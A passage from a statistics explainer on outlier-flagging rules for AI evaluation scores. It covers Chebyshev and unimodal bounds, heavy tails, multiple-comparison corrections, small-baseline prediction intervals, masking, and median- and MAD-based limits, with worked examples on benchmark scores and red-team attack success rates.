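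A model's scores reach this bound if they are 50 with probability three quarters, and 40 or 60 with probability one eighth each. The variance is 0.25 × 10² = 25, so the SD is 5, and a quarter of the scores lie exactly two SDs from the mean. The rule flags only scores beyond the limit, so it does not flag these. If the outer scores were very slightly rarer, the SD would shrink and the rule would flag them all, nearly 25 percent of the total. Klebanov and Volchenkova (2018) show in *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* that essentially only this three-point pattern attains the bound, and they expect such distributions to be very rare in applications.

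Most real distributions have a single peak, and assuming this cuts the bound by more than half. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality limits the share beyond k SDs to 4/(9k²) whenever k is above 1.63. At two SDs the limit is 11.1 percent, so coverage is at least 88.9 percent. *The Three Sigma Rule* (Pukelsheim, 1994) gives an elementary proof of the inequality.

The reason is that a one-peaked density can't pile up probability just outside the limit. It has to be at least as high all the way back to the peak. The worst shape is a spike at the mean with a flat spread around it. If a score lands on the spike with probability 1 − p and is otherwise spread evenly between −1 and 1, its SD is √(p/3), and the share beyond k SDs is

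p·(1 − k√(p/3)).

Suppose a share p of the scores is spread evenly around the mean and the rest equal the mean. The share of scores more than k standard deviations (SDs) from the mean is largest at p = 4/(3k²), where it equals 4/(9k²). For example, with k = 2, two thirds of the benchmark scores could be 50 and the rest spread evenly between 35 and 65. The SD is then 5, so the limits are 40 and 60, and one score in nine falls outside them.

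Flags on only one side have a tighter bound than Chebyshev's 25 percent. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of scores at least k SDs above the mean to 1/(1 + k²), which is 20 percent at two SDs. Its proof measures squared distances from a point below the mean and chooses the point that gives the tightest bound. Pukelsheim's proof allows any centre, so the same shift works for one-peaked distributions, where it lowers the bound to 4/9 of Cantelli's.

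| What the evaluator knows | Most that can lie beyond 2 SD | Most that can lie beyond 3 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and SD, both sides | 25% | 11.1% |
| Mean, SD and a single peak, both sides | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| Mean and SD, upper side only | 20% | 10% |
| Mean, SD and a single peak, upper side only | 8.9% | 4.4% |

The 4.9 percent bound is the three-sigma rule in Pukelsheim's title. An evaluator who is confident that the scores have a single peak can get at least 95 percent coverage, however heavy the tail, by setting the limits at three SDs, but the rule will then miss many moderate changes.

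AI scores may not have a single peak, because a baseline can mix small models with large ones. Suppose four fifths of the models score 50 and one fifth score 75. The mean is 55, the SD is 10, and the upper limit is exactly 75. One fifth is the largest share of scores that Cantelli's inequality allows at or above that limit. If the stronger group were slightly smaller than a fifth, the rule would flag every model in it. Those models would differ from the majority, but each would be ordinary for its group.

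### When the variance is infinite

Some quantities have no finite SD, as the previous section showed for the average number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem. If an evaluator applies the rule to them anyway, the flags disappear, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

When independent scores have a tail probability that falls roughly as x^(−α), with α between 0 and 2, their variance is infinite, and the chance that a score lies more than k sample SDs from the sample mean tends to zero as the number of scores, n, grows. This holds for any fixed k. Klebanov (2016) states the theorem in *Big Outliers Versus Heavy Tails*, and Klebanov and Volchenkova prove it.

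The argument is simplest when α is between 1 and 2. The true mean is then finite, so the sample mean converges to it, but the sample SD grows without bound because new extreme scores keep enlarging it. Limits set at a fixed multiple of that SD widen with it, so any given score eventually falls inside them.

The flagged share shrinks slowly toward zero as the number of scores n grows. The sample SD grows roughly as n^(1/α − 1/2), so the flagged share falls as n^(−(1 − α/2)). With α = 1.5, going from 100 scores to 10,000 roughly doubles the SD and cuts the flagged share to about a third. An evaluator may therefore still see flags in a small set of results, and see a smaller share flagged as results are added, even if the models haven't changed.

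A large number of flags is therefore poor evidence of a heavy tail. Klebanov describes how moving some of a distribution's probability to its mean can produce more flags while making both tails thinner. Moving half the probability of a normal distribution this way halves the chance of exceeding any given distance from the mean. But it also shrinks the SD by a factor of √2, so the share beyond two SDs rises from 4.6 to 7.9 percent. Something similar could happen if an evaluator tracks the change in score from one release to the next and half the releases barely change the score.

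In a simulation, Klebanov and Volchenkova drew 500 values from a distribution confined to the range from −1 to 1. About 95 percent of the probability was spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the rest over the whole range. Although the distribution has no tail beyond that range, at least six values lay more than five SDs from the mean, a distance that a normal distribution exceeds about once in 1.7 million draws. Two-SD limits would still be expected to flag only 3.8 percent of values, again close to the figure for a normal distribution.

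A three-SD limit flags more scores from every heavy-tailed distribution in the first table than from the normal. Klebanov and Volchenkova's conclusion that outliers and heavy tails are probably inversely related is therefore too strong for the limits evaluators use. The inverse relation does hold for sufficiently extreme tails, and the theorem covers those with infinite variance. They are right, however, that counting scores beyond a multiple of the SD does not measure how heavy a tail is. The plots described in the previous section are better suited to that.

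### Thirty metrics at once

A model report may include dozens of scores. With 30 metrics and normal scores, the two-SD rule produces 30 × 0.0455 = 1.4 false flags per model on average. If the metrics are independent, three models in four will get at least one. Correlation between metrics doesn't change the average, but it bunches the flags together, so some models get none and others get several from a single cause.

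The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false flag across 30 metrics at or below 5 percent, the evaluator allows each metric a false-flag rate of 5/30, or about 0.17 percent. For normal scores, this puts the limits at 3.14 SDs from the mean.

The correction is valid for any distribution and any correlation between metrics, but the conversion from 0.17 percent to 3.14 SDs is valid only for the normal curve. The correction moves the limits from about 2 SDs, where a heavy tail hardly changes the rate of false flags, to 3.14 SDs, where it changes the rate a great deal. Scores that follow the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom exceed 3.14 SDs 1.2 percent of the time, about seven times the intended rate. Across 30 independent metrics, the chance of at least one false flag is 31 percent for these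 scores and 38 percent for exponential scores, instead of the intended 5 percent.

To keep the false-flag rate at 5 percent across all the checks, t-distributed scores would need limits 6.3 SDs from the mean, twice as far out as normal scores would. An evaluator who assumed only that the distribution has a single peak would need 16 SDs, and one who assumed nothing would need 24.5. Limits this wide would miss almost all faults. Correcting for multiple checks therefore requires knowing the shape of the far tail, which a short record of past models can't show.

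### How many flags are real?

To judge how likely a flag is to be real, an evaluator needs to know the base rate as well as the false-flag rate. The base rate is the share of scores that actually have something wrong with them.

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 checks, and in 20 of them a fault has raised the score by three SDs. If the scores would otherwise be normally distributed, the two-SD rule flags 84 percent of the faulty scores, or about 17. It also flags the expected 4.55 percent of the other 980 scores, or about 45. Only 27 percent of the flags therefore mark real faults.

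| Limit and distribution | Real flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD, normal | 16.8 | 44.6 | 27% |
| 2 SD, Student t | 18.2 | 39.7 | 31% |
| 3 SD, normal | 10.0 | 2.6 | 79% |
| 3 SD, Student t | 10.0 | 13.6 | 42% |

At two SDs, the share of flags that are real depends little on the shape of the distribution and heavily on the base rate of faulty scores. If 100 of the 1,000 scores were faulty instead of 20, 67 percent of the flags would be real for normal scores. At three SDs, the shape matters too. Raising the cutoff from two SDs to three loses some real flags with either distribution, but it increases the real share much less when scores are t-distributed.

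Real base rates for faults in model scores are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns faulty benchmark questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier human annotations of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These annotations mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, a base rate of 8.8 percent.

Their method assumes that a model's average score captures its ability. If so, models that answer one question correctly should tend to do better on the others, and the correlations between questions should not be negative. Instead of applying a two-SD rule, the method ranks questions by how badly they violate this expectation, and human experts review the worst 50. On the best of nine benchmarks, the experts found real flaws in 42 of the 50 flagged questions, or 84 percent. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’*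 (2025) presents the 84 percent as the result across all nine, but in the paper it is the highest result for any one benchmark.

Comparing 84 percent with the base rate of 8.8 percent would exaggerate the gain, because the two figures count different flaws. The experts included questions on which the automatic grader rejected correct answers, such as "$7.00" where it expected "$7", but the earlier annotations did not. When Truong and colleagues included these questions, about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, so a random selection would have found a flaw about 30 percent of the time under that definition.

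Ranking has a clear advantage over a fixed limit because the number of flags depends on how much the experts can review, not on an assumed tail. But it can miss many faulty questions even when most of its flags are correct. If all 50 flagged questions on GSM8K had been among the 88 annotated ones, the method would still have missed 38. It can also falsely flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill, because such a question may correlate negatively with the rest.

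The method also needs a large baseline. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and its precision on GSM8K fell when they used fewer.

Faulty questions can also make an ordinary model look unusual. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. An evaluator who flagged its original score would have been right to investigate, but would have traced the low score to errors in the benchmark.

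## What goes wrong when the limits come from a few past models?

With only a few past models, the two-SD rule flags too many new scores and too few of the scores used to set the limits. Even if all scores come from the same normal distribution, a new score falls outside limits based on five past scores about one time in seven. If the score being tested is one of the five, the rule can't flag it, whatever its value.

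### Limits for one new score

Suppose n baseline scores and one new score come independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The new score varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the baseline mean varies around it with variance σ²/n. The two are independent, so their difference has variance σ²(1 + 1/n).

Runestone Academy applies the same sum to 130 body temperatures with an SD of 0.733 degrees, and the extra term raises the SD only to 0.735. With five scores, the term raises the SD by nearly 10 percent.

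The evaluator doesn't know σ and has to use the baseline SD, s, in its place. The ratio

T = (new score − baseline mean) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

then follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal curve because s is sometimes far too small. *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005) uses this fact to prove that the range

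mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

contains the next score with the stated probability. Here t is the value that T exceeds, in one direction or the other, 5 percent of the time if the evaluator wants 95 percent coverage. Statisticians call this range a prediction interval.

The true coverage of the two-SD rule is the probability that the same ratio, T, lies within 2/√(1 + 1/n) of zero. With three baseline scores, that cutoff is √3 and T has two degrees of freedom. The probability that T lies within t of zero is then t/√(2 + t²), so coverage is √3/√5, or 77.5 percent.

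| Baseline scores | Coverage of the two-SD rule | SDs needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.5% | 4.97 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 3.04 |
| 6 | 87.7% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 2.37 |
| 20 | 93.4% | 2.14 |
| 30 | 94.1% | 2.08 |

The six benchmark scores in the first section have a mean of 66 and an SD of 2.9, which gives two-SD limits of 60.2 and 71.8. The 95 percent prediction limits are wider, at 58.0 and 74.0, so the seventh model's score of 73 no longer gets a flag. With six baseline scores on each of 30 metrics, the two-SD rule would raise an average of 3.7 false flags per model, compared with 1.4 if the true means and SDs were known.

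Most of the lost coverage comes from estimating the SD. If an evaluator with five scores knew σ and had to estimate only the mean, coverage would be 93.2 percent. But the SD of five normally distributed scores ranges from 0.35 to 1.67 times the true SD in the middle 95 percent of cases.

In *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a 1952 report for the agency that is now NIST, Proschan warned that experimenters "may be seriously deluding themselves" if they expect a range built from a sample's mean and spread to hold a known share of future observations. In his example, a quality engineer with voltages from 30 batteries needs limits 2.079 SDs from the mean, where 1.96 would be enough if the true mean and SD were known.

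### Average coverage and the coverage of one baseline

Proschan shows that the chance of the next score falling inside the limits equals the share of the population inside them, averaged over repeated baselines. The 85.8 percent for five scores is such an average, so the limits from any one baseline can contain a much larger or smaller share of the population.

With five scores, there is a 9 percent chance that s is less than half of σ. The two-SD limits then contain at most 68 percent of ordinary scores, and they stay that narrow for every later model the evaluator checks against the same baseline. Flags on several successive models might therefore all result from one unluckily narrow baseline.

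Albert and Johnson (1951), in *On the Estimation of Central Intervals which Contain Assigned Proportions*, calculated how many observations are needed to keep these fluctuations within bounds. An evaluator can instead widen the limits. With five baseline scores, the limits must be about 5.1 SDs from the mean to give 95 percent confidence that they contain at least 95 percent of ordinary scores.

Wider limits miss more faults. Suppose a fault raises a new score by three true SDs. With five baseline scores, the two-SD rule catches it about 81 percent of the time, and the 95 percent prediction limits only about 55 percent. Only more baseline scores can improve both error rates at once, and the obvious supply is older models, which are less comparable with the new one. (If scores follow a trend, the evaluator can predict around the trend line, which a later section covers.)

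A larger baseline also can't correct for scores that aren't normally distributed. Averages of many scores tend towards a normal distribution, but the distribution of a single new score doesn't change with n, so the prediction interval still depends on normality when n is large.

### Why five scores can never flag one of their own

An evaluator may also want to check the past scores for outliers. Here the two-SD rule has the opposite problem and can miss them, because an outlier in the baseline enlarges the SD used to judge it.

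Let d be one score's distance from the mean of all n scores. Distances from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 distances add up to −d. Their squares have the smallest possible total when they are all equal, and that total is d²/(n − 1). The sum of all the squared distances is (n − 1)s² by definition, so

(n − 1)s² ≥ d² + d²/(n − 1) = d²·n/(n − 1).

Rearranging gives

|d|/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

In a set of five scores, none can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the set's mean. If four models solve 60 percent of the tasks and a broken harness gives the fifth a score of zero, the zero is 1.79 standard deviations below the mean, so the two-standard-deviation limits don't flag it.

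Samuelson (1968), in *How Deviant Can You Be?*, proved the same bound with a different argument. Replacing two unequal values with their average lowers the SD without changing the mean, so in the most extreme case all values but one are equal. He divides by n instead of n − 1 when calculating the SD, so his bound is √(n − 1). He concluded that among the 3.6 billion people then alive, nobody could be more than 60,000 SDs from the mean on any measure.

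With six scores, the bound rises to 2.04, which makes a flag possible but hardly useful. The rule flags the sixth score only if it is at least 10.7 SDs from the mean of the other five, measured in their own SD. A three-SD limit is even worse. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, list maximum distances of 2.85 SDs for ten values and 3.02 for eleven, so a three-SD rule cannot flag any score in a record of ten.

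A formal test lowers the limit as the record gets shorter. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes one for finding a single outlier in roughly normal data. For five scores, its limit at the 5 percent level is 1.72 SDs, just under the maximum of 1.79. This test would flag the broken harness, but it isn't designed for records with two bad scores.

### How two bad scores hide each other

In another invented example, attacks succeeded against eight past models 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 30 and 28 percent of the time. The rule flags neither of the last two scores, though most readers would pick them out at once. The mean is 9.25 and the SD is 12.2, so the upper limit is 33.7. The scores of 30 and 28 are 1.70 and 1.53 SDs above the mean.

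This problem, called masking, also affects new scores. If 20 percent of attacks succeeded against a ninth model, its score would be only 0.9 SDs above the mean and would not be flagged. The six low scores alone have a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 0.8, so the new score would be about 21 SDs above their mean.

Higher scores would not have made the problem easier to detect. If two scores share the same high value, the argument used for the single-score bound shows that neither can be more than

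√((n − 1)(n − 2)/(2n))

If two of eight models have equally high scores, neither score can be more than 1.62 SDs above the mean, so the rule would flag neither model even if both had given way to 95 percent of attacks. The rule can flag such a pair only if there are at least eleven scores. It also misses both outliers in Iglewicz and Hoaglin's example of ten numbers, where eight lie between 2.1 and 2.6 and the others are 8.2 and 8.3. The two large numbers are only 1.87 and 1.91 SDs above the mean.

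### Why leaving out one score doesn't solve it

Comparing each suspect score with the other seven doesn't make the two-SD rule valid, because a two-SD rule based on seven scores flags 11 percent of ordinary new scores. The proper 95 percent prediction limit for seven scores is 2.62 SDs from their mean. Leaving out 30 gives a baseline with a mean of 6.3 and an SD of 9.6, so 30 is 2.47 SDs above the mean. Leaving out 28 instead puts 28 at 2.07 SDs above the mean of the rest. Both scores now exceed two SDs, but neither reaches 2.62.

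Each suspect is still judged against a baseline that contains the other. Even if both scores were 95 percent, each would be at most 2.27 SDs from the mean of the other seven, again below 2.62. The problem also affects new scores. If 30 is removed and 28 kept, the two-SD upper limit is 25.5, so a new score of 20 still passes.

More data makes bad scores easier to flag, but additional bad scores can cancel that benefit. If two of ten scores are equally high and far from the rest, each can be at most 2.67 SDs from the mean of the other nine. That is beyond the prediction limit of 2.43 for nine baseline scores, so both can be flagged. If three of the ten are equally high, the maximum falls to 1.76, and none of them can be flagged.

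Removing one outlier at a time and testing again can also fail, because masking may stop the process at the first test. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* gives an example with 54 values. The most extreme is 3.118 SDs from the mean, below the limit of 3.158, so a one-at-a-time test stops without finding any outliers. The generalized test continues, up to a maximum number of outliers chosen in advance. After two removals, the most extreme remaining value is 3.179 SDs from the mean, above the limit of 3.143. The test counts outliers up to the last step at which the distance exceeds the limit, so it reports three.

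When this procedure is applied to the eight attack success rates, 30 is 1.70 SDs from the mean, below the first step's limit of 2.13. With 30 removed, 28 is 2.26 SDs from the mean of the remaining seven scores, above the second step's limit of 2.02, so the procedure identifies both scores as outliers. However, its limits may be unreliable for only eight values. NIST describes them as reasonably accurate from 15 values and very accurate from 25. Limits based on the median would also flag both scores.

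Looking for outliers by eye takes little effort but is unreliable. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe an experiment by Collett and Lewis in which students searched for an outlier planted among nine normal values. The students did much better when the values were sorted, and they were more likely to call the largest value an outlier when the data were more spread out, which is the reverse of what a good test should do.

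An evaluator who deletes extreme but genuine scores will get narrower limits and more false flags on later models. *Outliers* (2015), a set of MIT course notes, gives an example with 26 measurements of the heat needed to vaporize platinum, five of them far above the rest. Dropping those five cuts the SD from about 4.4 to 0.7, but according to the notes, the smaller figure may understate the true variability. NIST advises correcting or deleting values known to be wrong, and deleting others only after careful consideration.

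### Clean and contaminated references in AI evaluation

The experiment with planted false passes in *DualEval*, mentioned in the first section, shows a related effect. Its method estimates the ability of 18 models and the difficulty of each test item, then predicts the probability p that a given model solves a given item. A pass counts as y = 1 and a failure as y = 0. The suspicion score is roughly

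(y − p)/√(p(1 − p)),

which is the distance between result and prediction in standard deviations.

The researchers changed between 0.5 and 5 percent of the results they had selected as candidates. They recorded false passes on benchmark items and raised the quality scores of poor answers to open-ended prompts by two standard deviations. The table compares the detector fitted to clean data with the one refitted to the altered data.

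| Detector | Planted benchmark passes | Planted quality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to clean data | AUROC above 0.995, AUPRC 0.80–0.99 | AUROC 0.93–0.98, AUPRC 0.28–0.83 |
| Refitted to altered data | Better than chance, less sensitive | Better than chance, less sensitive |

AUROC is the probability that a planted result gets a higher suspicion score than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUPRC summarizes the share of flags that are correct across all possible cutoffs. *DualEval* plots the refitted detector's results without stating the values. It attributes the loss to the refitted model absorbing some of the false passes into its estimates of ability and difficulty, much as the SD absorbed the scores of 30 and 28.

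Planting the false passes where a pass was least likely made them easier for both detectors to find. Even so, the clean detector's AUPRC fell as low as 0.28 on quality scores while its AUROC stayed at 0.93 or above, because so few results were faulty.

A large distance in this scheme is also weaker evidence than it would be under a normal curve. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest of the 18 models, correctly answered a specialized medical question despite a predicted chance of about 3 percent, which gave a suspicion score of 5.4 standard deviations. At that rate, such a pass should happen about once in 30 attempts, so thousands of model-item pairs will include many of them. The question was multiple choice, so a lucky guess could explain the correct answer as well as leaked training data could.

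*Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) reports tests on general tabular data rather than AI scores. Two standard detectors that judge each record by its nearest neighbours lost 11 and 17 AUROC points when the reference data contained anomalies. A method that excels with clean reference data can therefore be a poor choice for an evaluator who doesn't know whether the data is clean.

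### How heavy tails make the SD less reliable

An extreme score can distort the SD even when it isn't an error. Such scores are normal in a heavy-tailed distribution, and the SD of a short baseline depends a lot on whether it happens to contain one.

In the previous section's benchmark, scores cluster around 50, except that one model in a hundred scores 20 or 80. These extreme scores raise the true SD to 4.2, and limits based on it cover 98.5 percent of scores. But a baseline of six models has a 94 percent chance of containing no extreme score, in which case its SD reflects only the ordinary models and the limits are too narrow. In the other 6 percent of cases, the SD jumps to about 12 and the limits extend roughly 25 points on each side of the mean. Average coverage is about 87.5 percent, 11 percentage points lower than with the true limits.

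For larger baselines, a formula gives the typical error of the estimated SD as a share of the true one:

½√((κ − 1)/n).

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a score's distance from the mean in SDs. It is 3 for the normal distribution, 6 for the Laplace and 9 for the exponential. With 100 scores, the error is about 7 percent for normal data and 14 percent for exponential data, so an evaluator needs four times as many scores for the same precision if the data are exponential. For Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, κ is infinite, so the formula gives no finite error even though the SD is finite.

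*Outliers* shows an extreme case with seven simulated samples of 20 values from the Cauchy distribution (Student's t with 1 degree of freedom), which has no true SD. The sample SDs ranged from 1.8 to 22.8. The sample with the largest SD contained −85.95 and 49.6. These two values widened the limits so much that −10.42 was well inside them, even though the other 17 values were all within 4.75 of zero. All seven medians were within 1.78 of zero, the true centre.

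## Do median-based limits repair the rule?

Median-based limits only partly repair the rule. They prevent the masking described in the previous section, where a few extreme baseline scores keep themselves and others from being flagged. But they don't restore 95 percent coverage when ordinary scores have a heavy tail, and for several common distributions they produce two to four times as many false flags as the two-SD rule.

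The best-known case for median-based limits comes from psychology. In *Detecting outliers*, Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013) criticized the common practice of setting limits at three SDs from the mean, because outliers distort both the mean and the SD. They recommended measuring distances from the median instead.

### The median, the MAD and the breakdown point

The textbook chapter *Robust summaries* gives an example with 500 men's heights, one of them entered as 180 feet. That single value raises the mean to 6.1 feet and the SD to 7.8 feet, so two-SD limits run from −9.5 to 21.7 feet. The median is a sensible 5.74 feet, and it would be the same if the wrong entry were a million feet.

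The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The evaluator finds the median, takes each score's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 SDs of its centre, so its MAD is 0.6745 SDs. Multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives an estimate of the SD. For the heights, this scaled MAD is 0.237 feet, just under three inches.

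An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of the scores that must be replaced with arbitrary numbers to push the estimate beyond any bound. Replacing one score is enough for the mean or the SD. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of about 50 percent. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, gives this as the highest possible value for any estimate that shifts and stretches along with the data. If most of the scores are bad, no calculation can identify the genuine ones. In a baseline of eight, the median and the MAD can withstand three bad scores.

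### The eight attack success rates again

In the earlier example, attacks succeeded against eight past models 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 30 and 28 percent of the time, and the two-SD rule flagged none of them. The median is 3. The distances from it, from smallest to largest, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 25 and 27, so the MAD is 1 and the scaled MAD is 1.48. Limits set two scaled MADs either side of the median run from just above 0 to just below 6. This rule, often called the Hampel identifier, flags 28 and 30, as well as the ninth model's score of 20, which had passed the two-SD rule.

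Tukey's fences, the limits drawn in most box plots, use quartiles. If Q1 and Q3 are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted scores, and IQR is the distance between them, the fences are

Q1 − 1.5·IQR and Q3 + 1.5·IQR.

Boxplot fences, which sit 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles, lie 2.7 SDs from the mean for normal scores and flag 0.7 percent of them. Their breakdown point is only 25 percent, because bad scores that make up a quarter of the data can reach a quartile. With two bad scores out of eight, the result depends on how the software calculates quartiles. If Q3 is the median of the upper four scores, it is 16, the upper fence is 37, and neither high score is flagged. The default method in the statistical language R interpolates between ranked scores and gives a Q3 of 10 and a fence of 22, which flags both. The MAD avoids this dependence on software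 defaults, so it is a better choice for short baselines.

### More false flags from a heavy tail

The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom shows the cost. An earlier section derived the share of its scores within k SDs of the mean:

C(k) = (2/π)·[k/(1 + k²) + arctan k].

Half the scores lie within one MAD of the centre, so C(k) = 0.5 and the bracket must equal π/4, which gives k = 0.4416. The MAD is therefore 0.4416 SDs, and multiplying it by 1.4826 gives a scaled MAD of 0.655 SDs. Limits set at two scaled MADs are 1.31 SDs from the centre rather than 2. Since C(1.31) is 89.2 percent, the rule flags 10.8 percent of ordinary scores.

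| Distribution | 2 SD | 2 scaled MADs | 3 scaled MADs | Tukey's fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.7% |
| Laplace | 5.9% | 12.8% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.1% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Exponential | 5.0% | 12.0% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Log-normal, log-SD 1 | 3.7% | 15.4% | 9.7% | 7.8% |

These figures assume that the evaluator knows the true median, MAD and quartiles. A heavy tail inflates the SD, but the MAD depends on the middle half of the scores, so the tail can grow without moving the MAD-based limits, and more scores fall outside them. The contrast is greatest for the Cauchy distribution, where the share flagged by the two-SD rule falls toward zero as scores accumulate, but limits at two scaled MADs flag 21 percent however many scores there are.

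With 30 metrics that follow the t distribution, limits of two scaled MADs would raise an average of 3.2 false flags per model. Wider limits would raise fewer, but the width needed depends on the tail of the distribution. For 95 percent coverage, the limits must be 1.96 scaled MADs from the median for normal scores, 2.8 for the t distribution, 3.2 for the exponential and 4.7 for the log-normal. Choosing the multiple therefore requires knowledge of the distribution that the evaluator did not have.

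### Bad scores or a long tail?

Median-based limits work best when most scores follow a normal curve and a few come from a different distribution. In the earlier benchmark, where most scores cluster around 50 and one model in a hundred scores 20 or 80, the two-SD rule did not flag a score of 57. Limits set two scaled MADs from the median fall at 43.9 and 56.1. They flag the 57 and all the extreme scores, and they flag 5.3 percent of scores in total, which is close to the nominal rate.

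It is often impossible to tell from a short record whether an extreme score comes from outside the distribution or from its tail. Rousseeuw gives ten incomes on a log scale, nine between 9.5 and 10.5 and one at 15.21. The largest is 2.8 SDs from the mean, so a three-SD rule doesn't flag it, but its distance from the median is 31 times a robust measure of spread based on the interquartile range. He calls it a very pronounced outlier, but concedes that all ten incomes could have come from a single long-tailed or skewed distribution, and that it would take a much bigger sample to tell. Even a flag this extreme is a good reason to examine a score, but not enough to show that it comes from outside the distribution.

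In the earlier baseline of small and large models, four fifths score around 50 and one fifth around 75. If both groups have an SD of 3, the limit of two scaled MADs above the median is about 59, so the median-based rule flags practically every large model. Rousseeuw calls this flagging of regular observations swamping. The two-SD limit is about 76 and flags fewer than half of the large models. If the new model is also large, a baseline of large models is the better repair.

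### What the MAD loses when scores are few

On normal data, the MAD is much less precise than the SD. NIST gives its efficiency as 37 percent, so an evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many scores to estimate the spread equally well. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is 64 percent.

The six benchmark scores from the first section, 62, 64, 65, 67, 68 and 70, have a median of 66 and a scaled MAD of 2.97, almost the same as their SD of 2.90. If the 64 were 65, the SD would fall by 4 percent, but the scaled MAD would fall by 25 percent, to 2.22, and the upper limit would drop from 71.9 to 70.4. Changing one score by one point, which is well within the measurement error of a 500-task test, therefore makes the rule noticeably stricter.

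The multipliers that widen two-SD limits into prediction intervals don't work for the MAD either, because they are derived from the distribution of the SD. To get a given coverage from the MAD of six scores, an evaluator has to find the multiplier by simulation, and it is valid only for the distribution simulated.

### Skewed scores

Plain MAD limits are symmetrical, so skewed scores produce too many flags on one side and too few on the other. Suppose attacks succeeded against five past models 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent of the time. The median is 4 and the MAD is 3, so two scaled MADs give an upper limit of 12.9. The rule flags 16, although it continues the doubling pattern of the other four, and it cannot flag any low rate because the lower limit is below zero.

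One remedy is to calculate separate MADs for the scores above and below the median. The scores at or below 4 have distances of 0, 2 and 3, with a median of 2. Those at or above 4 have distances of 0, 4 and 12, with a median of 4. The upper limit rises to 15.9, so 16 still barely gets a flag. For exponential scores with a known distribution, the same change cuts the false-flag rate from 12.0 to 6.4 percent.

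The adjusted box plot, which Hubert and Vandervieren introduced in 2008, stretches Tukey's fences according to a measure of skew called the medcouple (MC). For every pair made of one score at or below the median and one at or above it, the evaluator calculates

(distance above − distance below)/(gap between the two scores).

The medcouple is the median of these values. It is zero for symmetrical data and approaches 1 when the upper side is much longer. For positive skew, the fences become

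Q1 − 1.5·e^(−4MC)·IQR and Q3 + 1.5·e^(3MC)·IQR.

In the example, MC is 1/3, Q1 is 2 and Q3 is 8, which puts the upper fence at 8 + 9e, or 32.5.

Another approach is to convert the five scores to base-2 logarithms first, which gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their median is 2 and their MAD is 1, so limits two scaled MADs from the median are −0.97 and 4.97. These convert back to 0.51 percent and 31 percent.

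| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit | Is 16 flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scaled MADs | −4.9% | 12.9% | Yes |
| Separate MADs | −1.9% | 15.9% | Yes |
| Tukey's fences | −7.0% | 17.0% | No |
| Adjusted box plot | −0.4% | 32.5% | No |
| Two scaled MADs on logarithms | 0.51% | 31% | No |
| Two scaled MADs on log-odds | 0.47% | 27% | No |

Only the last two methods can flag an unusually low score. For both, the evaluator only has to choose the scale, and can base that choice on what the score measures. The medcouple estimates the skew from the scores themselves, and five scores are hardly enough for a reliable estimate.

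Even with larger samples, the adjusted box plot reduces false flags but doesn't eliminate them. Bardet and Dimby (2015), in *A new non-parametric detector of univariate outliers for distributions with unbounded support*, drew clean samples of 100 values and counted how many had at least one false flag on the high side. With exponential data, Tukey's ordinary fence produced a false flag in 99 percent of samples and the adjusted fence in 34 percent. With log-normal data, the figures were 100 and 71 percent.

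### When a transformation fails

Zeros are the most common obstacle to log and log-odds transforms, because neither gives them a finite value. After either transform, a single zero makes limits based on the mean and SD meaningless. The median and the MAD stay finite as long as zeros are a minority, but limits based on them still flag every zero.

A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure before taking log-odds. This turns zero successes in 50 attempts into a rate of about 1 percent, and zero in 500 into about 0.1 percent. Two models that both resisted every attack can end up with very different log-odds because one was tested with more attempts. The fix is reasonable when every model was tested with the same number of attempts, and misleading otherwise.

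Scores at the ceiling cause the same trouble, since the log-odds of 100 percent are plus infinity. A transformation also can't recover differences that the test didn't measure, so if six of eight models get every question right, their scores are tied on every scale.

The Yeo–Johnson transformation accepts zeros and negative numbers. For scores y of zero or more, it uses ((y + 1)^λ − 1)/λ, and software picks the power λ that makes the data look closest to normal. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Pang, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to battery measurements, where one cell supplies hundreds of data points. With eight model scores, one outlier could determine λ, and the transformation would then help to hide that outlier, so it is safer to choose the scale before anyone sees the scores.

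### When more than half the scores are zero

Median-based limits can fail on red-teaming data because the MAD can be 0. Suppose evaluators make 200 attacks on each of eight past models and record 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes. The median is 0, and five of the eight distances from it are also 0, so the MAD and both limits are 0. The rule flags three of the eight baseline models, and it will flag any new model on which even one attack succeeds.

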